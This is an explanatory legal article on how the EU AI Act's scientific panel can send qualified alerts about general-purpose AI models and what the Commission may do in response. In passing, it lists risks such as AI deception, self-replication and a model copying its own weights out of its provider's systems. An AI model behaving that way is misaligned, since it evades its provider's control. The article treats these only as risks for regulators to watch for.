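# Qualified alerts under Article 90 of the EU AI Act: how the scientific panel can warn of systemic risk from general-purpose AI models

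## What is a qualified alert, and why does the AI Act provide for one?

A qualified alert is a formal, reasoned warning about a general-purpose AI model that a panel of independent scientists can send to the European Commission. Article 90 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), gives the panel this power. The article allows the Commission to investigate the model after receiving an alert, but does not require it to.

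### General-purpose AI models and systemic risk

The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A model is the trained network, while a system is a product that runs on one, such as a chatbot. *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model (GPAI model) as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. As a rough guide, the European Commission's question-and-answer document *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* points to models with at least a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that learned from large amounts of data without human labelling. Large models that generate text, images, audio or video are typical examples.

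The provider of a model is the company or body that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. This includes providers that are based outside Europe or offer the model for free, as long as the model is available on the EU market.

The Act defines "systemic risk" more narrowly than everyday use does. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced GPAI models. It must significantly affect the Union market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale from the model to the products that other companies build on it. The Commission's examples are a model that makes chemical or biological weapons easier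 to develop, and a loss of human control over a model that acts autonomously. A recruitment tool that discriminates against applicants can also do serious damage, but the Act handles it under its rules for high-risk AI systems.

The AI Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced models, which Kutterer (2024) counted among the difficulties with the political deal in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an early legal analysis. The Commission has since accepted, in its question-and-answer document, that some models below the state of the art may also pose systemic risks, for example through their reach or through scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools or carry out long tasks.

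### The AI Office, the AI Board and the scientific panel

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models. Under Article 3, every reference to the AI Office is a reference to the Commission, so an alert to the AI Office goes to the body that can investigate and order measures.

The AI Board consists of representatives of the member states. It coordinates the national authorities and advises the Commission, which must inform the Board before acting on an alert.

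The scientific panel, set up under Article 68 of the Act, has at most 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) describes the panel as one of three advisory bodies, alongside the AI Board and the Advisory Forum, which represents stakeholders such as industry and civil society. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) contains the panel's detailed rules, which allow the experts to start preparing an alert at any time on their own initiative, without waiting for a request from the AI Office.

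### How a model comes to count as one with systemic risk

One ground for an alert depends on *Article 51*, which, in the European Commission's text, contains two routes to systemic-risk status. Under one, a model has that status if suitable technical tools, such as benchmarks, show that it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes such capabilities when training the model took more than 10^25 (ten million billion billion) floating-point operations, which are single calculations with the kind of number computers use to represent fractions and very large values. The Commission's question-and-answer document, citing a 2024 estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the cost of training at that scale in the tens of millions of euros.

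Under the other route, the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, that a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Prighter's copy of *Annex XIII* begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of training computation (or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy use) and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The European Commission's text of *Recital 111* also lists the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to.

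Recital 111 also explains why the legislators wanted both. They regarded training computation as only "one of the relevant approximations" for what a model can do, and expected that people might understand a model's full capabilities better after its release. A developer with more efficient methods could reach the same capabilities with too little computation to trigger the presumption. The Commission must amend the threshold when technology makes that necessary, but in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 it is still 10^25.

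### The two grounds for an alert

Under Article 90(1)(a), the panel may send an alert when it has reason to suspect that a GPAI model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at ...". For example, panel members might test a model on sale in the EU and find that slightly rewording a request gets it to give usable instructions for growing a dangerous virus. They could then name the model, describe how the harm would come about and explain why it would spread beyond one country. A general worry that AI might one day help terrorists would not be concrete enough.

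This ground does not seem to require that the model already has systemic-risk status. *Article 52* in the European Commission's text allows the Commission to designate a model as one with systemic risk after an alert about a concrete risk. That power would have little use if such alerts could only concern models that already had the status. Some of the wording of Article 90 suggests otherwise, since its heading refers to "systemic risks" and an alert has to give a contact point for the provider of the model "with systemic risk concerned".

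Article 90(1)(b) also allows an alert when the panel has reason to suspect that a model meets the conditions of Article 51, without requiring the panel to point to any particular danger. Suppose a company releases a model with 200 billion parameters and reports training it on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments). A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, which gives 1.8 × 10^25 operations for this model, well above the threshold. If the company has never notified the Commission, the published figures alone would be a good reason for an alert.

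A model below the threshold is a harder case, because the panel would have to argue from test results, user numbers or the other criteria in Annex XIII. If benchmarks or other technical tools show that the model has high-impact capabilities, it meets the conditions of Article 51 without a Commission decision. The drafting is less clear for a model that could qualify only as the equivalent of the most advanced models. On a literal reading, such a model meets the conditions only once the Commission has decided that it does, and by then the panel would have nothing to warn about. The European Commission's text of *Recital 163* avoids this problem by referring to a model that meets the criteria "that would lead to" classification, which is presumably how the panel should read Article 90 too.

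Under both grounds, the panel needs a reason to suspect, a term that Article 3 does not define. It clearly means less than proof. The panel does not have to show that harm has happened or is more likely than not, and neither ground requires the provider to have broken the law. Establishing the facts comes after the alert, since the purpose of the Commission's follow-up under Article 90(2) is "assessing the matter". But an alert must be duly reasoned and describe the relevant facts, so the panel needs evidence that someone else can check.

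Newer parts of the Act suggest that the bar for a qualified alert is fairly low, although the evidence is mixed. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI (available on EUR-Lex). One new provision requires a national authority to have "well-founded and sufficient reasons to suspect" an infringement before it asks the AI Office to look into certain AI systems, which sounds stricter than what the panel needs. But another new provision lets the same authorities make much the same request with only "reason to suspect". The legislators do not appear to have chosen between these phrases very carefully.

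### What the alerts are for

The legislators set out their purpose in two recitals, which are numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. Recitals are not themselves binding, but they help readers interpret the articles. According to Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Recital 113*, the Commission should be able to designate a model that meets the requirements for systemic-risk status if it had not known about the model or the provider had failed to notify the Commission. Qualified alerts should add to the AI Office's own monitoring by bringing such models to its attention.

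Qualified alerts are needed because the Act relies heavily on self-reporting by companies that know far more about their training runs than any outsider does. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the high-impact condition, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Systemic-risk status brings extra duties, including model evaluations, incident reports and cybersecurity measures, so a provider has some incentive not to notify. A provider could also fail to notify by mistake. Under recital 111, the computation total includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as well as the main training run, so a company that counts only the main run could wrongly believe its model is below the threshold.

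Under recital 163, the panel should support the AI Office's monitoring, and its alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". The recital covers both grounds for an alert, whereas recital 113 deals only with models that may deserve systemic-risk status. Alerts are therefore also useful for models that the Commission already knows well. Even if a provider has notified its model on time and complied with every duty, the panel could still find a danger that the provider and the AI Office had missed.

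Under Article 90, the Commission "may" act on an alert but does not have to. Recital 163 refers to an alert that "triggers" an investigation, which sounds automatic, but the article is the binding text. Outside scientists often lack the documents they would need to test a suspicion, so the recital also provides for the panel to ask the Commission to require information from a provider.

### Origin in the 2023 negotiations

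The Commission's original 2021 proposal contained no specific rules for GPAI models. According to Kutterer, the Commission expected suppliers of pre-trained models only to cooperate with the companies that built systems on them. In December 2022, the member states agreed on a position that extended some requirements to general-purpose AI but still concentrated on high-risk uses. The European Parliament went further in June 2023 and proposed duties for the developers of foundation models, which the Act now calls GPAI models.

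The qualified alert was in the draft by 28 November 2023, when the Spanish presidency sent member states a compromise text before the last round of talks (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023). That text let the scientific panel send a qualified alert and let the AI Office classify a model on the basis of it. The presidency argued that rules for GPAI models would need a new, more centralised system of oversight, including an AI Office with strong links to scientists, so the alert seems to have entered the draft with those rules. It is less clear who first proposed it, because Kutterer reports that the deal also drew on Commission proposals that were not public.

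Negotiators changed two rules that affect the alert before the law was final. The November draft set the threshold for the presumption at 10^26 floating-point operations, and the political agreement of 8 December lowered it to 10^25. This brought more models under the presumption and left fewer for the Commission and the panel to identify case by case. The second change had the opposite effect. Under the draft, a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU would have qualified because of its reach. In the deal that Kutterer describes, this test became one of the factors the Commission considers, so a widely used model without high-impact capabilities now gets systemic-risk status only if the Commission decides so individually.

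### When the power began

The panel has had the power to send alerts since 2 August 2026. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts started to apply at different times. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's text of *Article 113*, Chapter V (the rules on GPAI models) and Chapter VII (the rules on governance and the panel's legal basis) applied from 2 August 2025. Article 90 is in Chapter IX, with most of the Commission's enforcement powers over GPAI models. Chapter IX is not among the chapters that applied early, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applies to it.

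For a year, providers had duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (European Commission) explains that the AI Office spent this period receiving information from providers and holding technical talks with them about compliance. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission also thought the AI Office could act on qualified alerts from August 2025, but this view is hard to reconcile with the dates in Article 113.

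The Digital Omnibus postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, but it did not amend Article 68 or Article 90, and its changes to Article 113 did not affect the date on which Article 90 began to apply. Its most closely related changes were a new requirement to give the AI Office adequate resources and a revised rule on the fees member states may have to pay when they call on the panel's experts.

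## Who sits on the scientific panel, and how were they chosen?

The scientific panel has 60 members, most of whom work in academia. The Commission selected them from more than 1,000 applicants under rules about expertise, nationality and independence from AI companies.

### Legal basis and tasks

Article 68 of the AI Act required the European Commission to set up the panel through an implementing act, a type of detailed law that needs the approval of the member states. The Commission did so in March 2025. Article 2 of its implementing regulation establishes the panel, and Article 3 contains the selection rules.

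Besides sending alerts, the panel helps develop tools and benchmarks for evaluating GPAI models and advises the AI Office on which models pose a systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. National market surveillance authorities, which check whether AI products comply with the law, can ask the panel for help. Individual members may also evaluate models on the Commission's behalf.

This range of work is one reason the panel is so large. It also means that most members will not be specialists in the danger an alert describes, although a majority of the panel must support the alert.

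### The selection rules

The Commission must recruit members through a public call. It decides how many to appoint, up to 60, after consulting the AI Board. Candidates need up-to-date expertise that is scientific, technical or sociotechnical (concerning how technology and society affect each other). This expertise can include knowledge of a particular sector, fundamental rights or equality.

Article 68 requires fair geographical representation, and the implementing regulation sets quotas for it. These cover the 27 EU member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, the three European Free Trade Association (EFTA) countries in the European Economic Area (EEA). Each of these 30 states should have between one and three nationals on the panel. The Commission can leave a state out if no qualified person from there applies, or if including one would leave gaps in the panel's expertise. Nationals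 of the 30 states must also make up at least four-fifths of the panel, without exception. On a panel of 60, that means at least 48 members.

In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) writes that the member states used their say over the implementing regulation to press for these quotas. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act negotiations, doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have an expert ready for the job. Zenner wanted the Commission to use the exceptions and look for people with direct experience of testing advanced models.

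The Commission considers gender only when two candidates are equally qualified, and must then prefer the one from the underrepresented gender. Qualified applicants who are not appointed go on a reserve list, from which the Commission can replace a member who leaves during the term.

Members serve for two years, and the Commission can renew their terms. The panel recommends a chair and a vice-chair from among its members by simple majority, and the Commission appoints them. The chair and vice-chair can each serve at most two terms in the post. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, jointly run the panel's secretariat. The panel therefore relies on the Commission for both its appointments and its staff, although Article 68 of the Act forbids members to take instructions from anyone.

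### The 2025 call and the 2026 appointments

The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) opened the call on 16 June 2025, with a deadline of 14 September. The detailed conditions are in the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025). Candidates needed a PhD in a relevant area or equivalent experience, together with a proven scientific impact on research into AI or its effects. They also had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas:

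- evaluating what GPAI models can do, how they tend to behave and what effects they have;
- methods for assessing risk;
- technical safeguards, such as filters and safety training;
- misuse and other harms from deployment, including biological and nuclear risks, manipulation of the public and discrimination;
- the use of models in cyberattacks;
- providers' own security, for example against the theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters);
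- risks that emerge from a model's own tendencies and abilities, such as deception or self-replication;
- measuring the computation used in training.

Several of these areas are useful for alerts. A specialist in measuring computation could work out whether a model has probably passed the 10^25 threshold, and someone who studies biological or cyber risks would be better placed to recognise a concrete danger.

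Applicants could attach a statement from a public authority vouching for their expertise. Zenner urged the Commission not to trust member states' recommendations blindly.

Zenner wrote in October 2025 that the call had attracted hundreds of applicants. The institutions of two panel members later put the number at more than 1,000 (Michely, 2026, *CISPA researcher Mario Fritz appointed to Scientific Panel of EU AI Office*; University of Hamburg, 2026), so at most about 6% of applicants won a place.

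The European Commission announced the 60 appointments on 1 June 2026, eight and a half months after applications closed. It did not explain the delay in its announcement. The number of applications and the need to balance nationality, gender and expertise may have slowed the selection, but this is a guess. The call for applications had also come late. Bertuzzi reported that the Commission hoped to act on alerts from August 2025, but people were still applying then.

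### The members and the national quotas

The European Commission's list gives each member's nationality, which makes it possible to check the quotas.

| Group | Countries | Members |
|---|---|---|
| EU states with three members each | Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Sweden | 21 |
| EU states with two members each | Austria, Czechia, Finland, Lithuania, Netherlands, Romania | 12 |
| EU states with one member each | The other 14 | 14 |
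| EEA-EFTA states | Iceland and Norway, one each | 2 |
| Other countries | Canada, United Kingdom and United States, two each; Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine, one each | 11 |

The panel has 49 members from EU and EEA-EFTA states, one more than the four-fifths rule requires. The 11 members from other countries include Vincent Lenders, a Swiss national, because Switzerland belongs to EFTA but not to the EEA.

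Every EU member state has at least one national on the panel. Of the 30 states in the European Economic Area, only Liechtenstein has none. The rules allow this if nobody qualified applied, which is plausible for a country of about 40,000 people.

The list doesn't show whether the quotas reduced the panel's expertise, as Zenner feared they would. Almost half the places went to guaranteeing one seat for each of the 29 states on the panel. The Commission gave 20 of the other 31 to second and third nationals of those states and 11 to people from elsewhere. The upper limits may have mattered as much as the guaranteed seats. Seven countries reached the cap of three, and with so many applicants, some of those countries probably had other qualified candidates. The Commission could also have appointed only one more person from outside the EU and the EEA.

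The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair. Ó hÉigeartaigh is a professor at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Five of the panel's 60 experts have links to the centre, including Ó hÉigeartaigh, two other academics there and two former members.

Other members come from a wide range of fields. Mario Fritz works on information security and machine learning at CISPA, a German research centre. Michèle Finck brings legal expertise, and the University of Tübingen's *Michèle Finck and the CZS Institute for AI and Law* (2026) links her appointment to the university's research on AI regulation. Katarzyna Wac is an expert in AI and digital health, according to the University of Geneva's *Katarzyna Wac selected as a leading expert* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, helped pioneer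 deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models. Mantas Mazeika works outside academia, as a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS, 2026), an American non-profit.

The panel also includes many machine-learning researchers. Ten members have ties to the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, a research network (ELLIS, 2026).

The quotas depend on nationality, not on where members work. Haralambos Mouratidis counts as a Greek member but leads a research institute in England, as the University of Essex's *Professor Haris Mouratidis appointed to European Union AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026) describes. Germany's Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems announced the selection of Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Zhijing Jin in *Selected to serve on the EU AI Act Scientific Panel*, but all three count towards the limit on members from outside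 the EU and the EEA because they are nationals of Egypt, Ukraine and China.

### Independence from AI companies

The main rule on independence is Article 10(2) of the implementing regulation. During their term, experts must be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship with" a provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models, "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity".

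The last part of this rule is awkwardly drafted. It could explain why the EU forbids such ties, in which case every contract with a provider would break the rule. More likely, it limits the ban to ties that could affect someone's judgement. Without that limit, the rule would exclude anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription, since that is a contract with a provider, and this would make little sense. It might also exclude a professor whose university puts its own AI tool into service, because the rule covers providers of any AI system and the university could count as one.

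The wording of the 2025 call was stricter. It required that candidates not work for a provider or have a contract with one, either when they applied or during their term, and it omitted the words about affecting independence. Since the implementing regulation lets the call set the selection criteria, the Commission could presumably have rejected an applicant under this stricter condition. But its power to dismiss a sitting member refers to the conditions in Article 10, which include the words about independence.

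Members must also declare any interest that could compromise their independence, or that people could reasonably see as doing so. The form that came with the call covers employment, consultancy, unpaid posts, advisory roles and research funding, both current and from the previous five years. It also covers current investments above a set value, patents and the interests of close family members. Someone who left an AI company shortly before applying could join the panel but would have to declare the job. Members must update their declarations when their circumstances change.

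The Commission publishes the declarations together with the members' biographies. According to the guidance in the call, a declared interest is not necessarily a conflict of interest. Commission officials decide whether it is one, and if so they can refuse to appoint the person or appoint them with restrictions, such as staying out of certain meetings, taking no part in drafting an opinion or abstaining from a vote. After appointment, the secretariat is responsible for identifying and managing conflicts, and the Commission must take them into account when it assigns tasks. The AI Office can also dismiss a member who breaks the independence rules.

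The implementing regulation requires the secretariat to publish members' declarations of interests, but not its conclusions about them. The public can therefore see that a member has declared a link to a company, but may not learn whether the secretariat considered it a conflict or what it did about it.

### Members whose employers test models for AI companies

The rules are least clear for people who work for organisations that evaluate AI models. AI companies often pay outside specialists to attack a model to find its weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. If a panel member personally had such a contract, Article 10(2) would apply directly, and the member would have to argue that the contract could not affect their independence.

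The specific ban in Article 10(2) does not seem to cover a member whose employer has a contract with an AI company, because the member is neither an employee of the company nor a party to a contract with it. The member still has a general duty to be independent of providers and a duty to declare interests. The declaration form covers support for the member's research organisation as well as for the member, and ends with an open question about anything else that could appear to undermine the member's independence. Such a case therefore depends mainly on how the secretariat handles conflicts of interest. A member who runs the organisation and negotiates its contracts would have a more direct interest than a junior researcher who works on something else.

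An organisation that earns part of its income from AI companies could be reluctant to criticise their models. A panel member could also be too hard on a competitor of their employer's client, or learn of a danger through confidential work and be unable to tell the panel. The AI Office said in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a workshop report of October 2026, that outside evaluators of models with systemic risk should be free of the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. This standard does not apply to the panel, but it would be odd for the AI Office to worry about such influence over an evaluator and ignore it when the evaluator's staff sit on the panel.

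But the panel would be much worse at its job without these outside evaluators. They are among the few people who have looked for dangerous capabilities in advanced models without working for the companies that built them, and a well-founded alert requires that experience. Zenner considered such evaluators necessary for an effective panel. Zenner also argued that many of the best researchers have some contact with industry, and that this need not be a problem as long as enough members have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group.

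Zenner's argument is more convincing for votes than for drafting. A few members with ties to a company could not decide a vote of 60 people, but the Commission usually gives a task to a rapporteur and two contributors, and one person could have a lot of influence in a group of three. It therefore seems sensible to let members with ties to a company share their technical knowledge with the panel, but not lead work on that company's models or those of its close competitors.

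Excluding them from the vote as well would make an alert harder to adopt if they still counted towards the panel's total membership. An alert needs a majority of all the panel's members, not just of those who vote, so each abstention would have the same effect as a vote against the alert.

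## How is an alert issued, and what can follow from it?

A qualified alert needs the support of 31 of the panel's 60 members. The AI Office then has two weeks to start investigating or close the alert. An investigation can end with the provider changing its model or taking it off the EU market, and the Commission can also designate the model as having systemic risk.

### Preparing and adopting an alert

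Members who start an alert on their own initiative under Article 7 of the European Commission's implementing regulation probably work unpaid, because the regulation provides a fee only for rapporteurs and contributors on tasks the AI Office has requested.

The panel can gather evidence through a hearing with companies, researchers or other stakeholders. If at least three members ask for one, the chair may have the secretariat organise it. The list of participants and the conclusions must be public, so a hearing about a single model would warn its provider. Hearings are better suited to general questions, such as how to test models for a certain kind of danger.

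Article 18 requires a simple majority of the panel's members to issue an alert, because it can have serious implications for a provider. If one member left and the Commission had not yet replaced them, 30 votes out of 59 would be enough. The panel's rules of procedure can add further steps, and they must cover voting by silence procedure, in which a text passes unless members object before a deadline. It is unclear whether the panel could adopt an alert this way, but an alert that 31 members had actively supported would be harder to dismiss than one passed by silence.

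Under Article 90(3) of the AI Act, an alert must contain at least:

- the provider's point of contact;
- a description of the relevant facts and the panel's reasons for the alert;
- any other information that the panel considers relevant, including what it has gathered itself.

The provider's contact is usually easy to find. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the Union before placing a model on the market.

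The panel sends the alert through a secure interface, where it can later correct, modify or withdraw it. The implementing regulation does not specify whether a withdrawal needs another vote. The rules of procedure should settle this, since it would be odd if one member could withdraw an alert that 31 had adopted. The regulation also requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except for confidential material, but this requirement does not mention alerts. The public might therefore not learn of an alert when the panel sends it.

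### The AI Office's decision

Under Article 19 of the implementing regulation, the AI Office must decide within two weeks of receiving a complete alert whether to launch any of the measures in Articles 91 to 93 of the Act. If it launches none, it must close the alert. The deadline applies only to this first decision, and the investigation can take much longer.

The AI Office can ask for more information at any time before it decides, and the alert does not count as complete until the answer arrives. On a literal reading, the two-week period then starts again. The regulation does not limit how often the AI Office can ask. It also allows questions to "the requesting member" of the panel, although an alert comes from the panel as a whole. The drafters may have copied this phrase from the rules on the panel's requests for information, where it also appears.

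The AI Office must inform the AI Board before it launches a measure. The Board cannot veto the measure, but the member states learn about the case early. The secretariat, in consultation with the chair, then appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise the Commission on the measures. These three need not be the members who prepared the alert.

### Requests for information

The first and mildest measure is a request for information. *Article 91* allows the European Commission to ask for the documentation the Act requires the provider to keep, and for anything else it needs to assess the provider's compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Before sending the request, the AI Office may hold a formal conversation with the provider, called a structured dialogue.

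The panel can issue an alert about a dangerous model without alleging a breach of the law, so a power to check compliance is not well suited to responding to such an alert. Article 90(2) probably solves this by letting the Commission use its powers to assess the matter the panel raised.

The Commission can also request information without an alert. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their additional duties.

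### Evaluations

*Article 92* in the European Commission's text allows the AI Office to evaluate a model for two purposes. The office may check the provider's compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient, and it may investigate the systemic risks of a model "with systemic risk", in particular after an alert about a concrete danger. In both cases, it must consult the Board, not just inform it.

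The AI Office cannot easily rely on the second purpose if the panel warns of a concrete danger in a model that does not have systemic-risk status. The Commission could first designate the model as having systemic risk, or it could request information and evaluate the provider's compliance if the answers were insufficient. It could also argue that Article 90(2) is enough on its own, but the provider might reply that each power still has its own conditions.

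The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detailed rules for evaluations. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand far more access than an ordinary customer has. Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, this can include the model's weights, source code, hosting infrastructure and every level of access available to the provider's own employees. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. This is useful because a provider that could watch the tests might adjust the model to pass them.

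The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It normally has to choose them through an open call or a procurement procedure, but it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. A member who found a problem could therefore then examine it with much better access. If the evaluation could affect the member's impartiality in a current panel task, the Commission must give that task to someone else.

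The independence check is also more specific than the one for joining the panel. The Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with the provider concerned, or any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, which is relevant to panel members whose employers test models for AI companies. None of these ties automatically excludes an expert. The provider can object to an expert, and the Commission may end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

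### Measures against a model

*Article 93* in the European Commission's text allows the Commission to request three kinds of measures from a provider where "necessary and appropriate". It can ask the provider to comply with the duties on documentation, copyright and authorised representatives in Articles 53 and 54. It can ask for measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at Union level. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A recall would have little effect if people have already downloaded the model's weights, because the provider does not control those copies.

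The first of these powers does not mention Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. If a provider neglected its risk assessments, the Commission could not use this power to make the provider comply. The Commission would have to evaluate the model and require mitigation, or fine the provider.

In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), Christoph describes the powers in Articles 91 to 93 as a sequence of escalating steps. The Commission is likely to proceed this way, but the law only partly requires it. An evaluation must come before mitigation measures, but the text sets no such condition for withdrawing or recalling a model. The Commission would still have to show that a milder measure was not enough, since EU law requires its decisions to be proportionate.

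Many cases may end in an agreement. The AI Office can hold a structured dialogue before it requests a measure, and the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission may then make the commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation without a formal finding that they broke the rules.

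Regulation 2026/1755 also allows interim measures in urgent cases, including a temporary ban on offering the model. These require both a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and evidence that at first sight shows an infringement. The Commission therefore could not use them against a provider that had followed every rule, even if the panel discovered an urgent danger in its model.

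Under Article 101, a provider that breaks the rules or ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Designation as a model with systemic risk

Designation gives the provider lasting extra duties. Under Articles 51(1)(b) and 52(4), the Commission uses the seven criteria in Annex XIII to decide whether a model is equivalent to the most advanced ones. They include technical criteria, such as size and test results, and two criteria on the model's reach among businesses and individual users. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market because of its reach.

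The annex does not weight the criteria, and recital 111 calls for an overall assessment, so a model can qualify even if it scores low on some of them. The European Commission notes in its answers on AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

The Commission can also designate a model under Article 52(1) if the provider should have notified the Commission about it but did not. According to the guidelines, if a designation is based on Annex XIII, the extra duties apply from the moment the Commission informs the provider. If the provider failed to notify, they apply from the moment the model met the condition for high-impact capabilities, and the provider may also be fined for that failure.

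Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, including with adversarial tests that try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the provider must assess and reduce these risks throughout the model's life, and reportable incidents include a model copying its own weights out of the provider's systems. An open-source provider also loses its exemption from some documentation duties. The Commission must keep a public list of models with systemic risk but can leave out confidential information.

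A provider has several chances to object. If it notifies the Commission of a model because of the compute threshold, it can argue in the notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The extra duties still apply while the Commission considers the argument. Under the guidelines, the Commission will send the provider a draft of any rejection and give it access to the file. The guidelines describe this procedure only for notified models. But the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to be heard before an adverse decision, so a provider facing designation should have similar protection.

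After a designation based on Annex XIII, the provider must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and its request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The provider can also challenge the designation in the EU courts.

### A puzzling cross-reference

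Article 52(4) allows the Commission to designate a model as presenting systemic risks on its own initiative or after an alert under "Article 90(1), point (a)", which covers concrete risks. The reference to point (a) is surprising because point (b) covers models that meet the conditions for systemic-risk status. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has this reference, so the Digital Omnibus did not change it. The Commission's guidelines also repeat it.

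It may be a mistake, because Article 51(1)(b) mentions designation after a qualified alert without limiting it to one ground, and recital 113 describes the alerts as a way to find models that may deserve systemic-risk status. The Act has at least one similar error nearby. Article 91(3) cites Article 68(2) for the panel's tasks, but that paragraph is about selecting the experts, and the tasks are in Article 68(3). The implementing regulation cites the correct paragraph.

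The reference could also be deliberate. A model that has high-impact capabilities already has systemic-risk status by law. If its provider has not notified the Commission, the Commission can designate the model under Article 52(1), however it learned about the model. On this view, Article 52(4) only needs to cover alerts about concrete dangers in other models. But this explanation leaves out models that pose no known concrete danger but are equivalent to the most advanced ones. The criteria in Annex XIII seem designed for these models.

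The answer matters little in practice, because the Commission may designate a model on its own initiative and can use what it has learned from an alert under point (b) to do so. The main risk is that a provider could challenge a decision that named such an alert as its legal basis. The Commission can avoid this by stating that it acted on its own initiative. The panel can also rely on both grounds when it has evidence of a concrete danger.

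Article 19 of the implementing regulation does not list designation among the possible responses to an alert. If the AI Office wanted to go straight to designation, it would apparently have to close the alert first. This should not prevent the designation, since the power comes from the Act, and the Commission would probably want to request information first anyway.

### A hypothetical example

Suppose a company releases a model with 70 billion parameters and reports training it on 15 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb, which the guidelines accept for some large language models, gives:

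6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

This is 63% of the threshold of 10^25, so the law does not presume that the model has high-impact capabilities.

Several panel members test the model and find that it comes close to the best models at long programming tasks, which it can complete with little supervision, but is clearly weaker at most other tasks. They also learn that about 25,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use it. They have not found a concrete danger, so they draft an alert under point (b), arguing that the model is equivalent to the most advanced ones. Of the panel's members, 34 vote for the alert.

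The panel sends the alert on 1 March. On 10 March the AI Office asks for details of the tests, and the panel supplies them on 24 March. The AI Office now has until 7 April to decide. It informs the Board and asks the company for its total computation, its own test results and its user numbers.

The company replies that its training data included text from a larger model with 400 billion parameters, which had generated 500 billion tokens for this purpose. Under the guidelines, the computation used to generate such private data counts, even for text the company later discarded. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 4 × 10^23 operations and brings the total to 6.7 × 10^24. The computation used to train the larger model does not count, which helps explain how a model below the threshold can be so capable. The guidelines allow estimates to be off by up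 to 30%, but even an error that large would leave the total below 10^25.

If the larger model had generated more than about 4.6 trillion tokens, the total would have exceeded the threshold, triggering the presumption and the duty to notify. The Commission could then have designated the model under Article 52(1) and fined the company for failing to notify.

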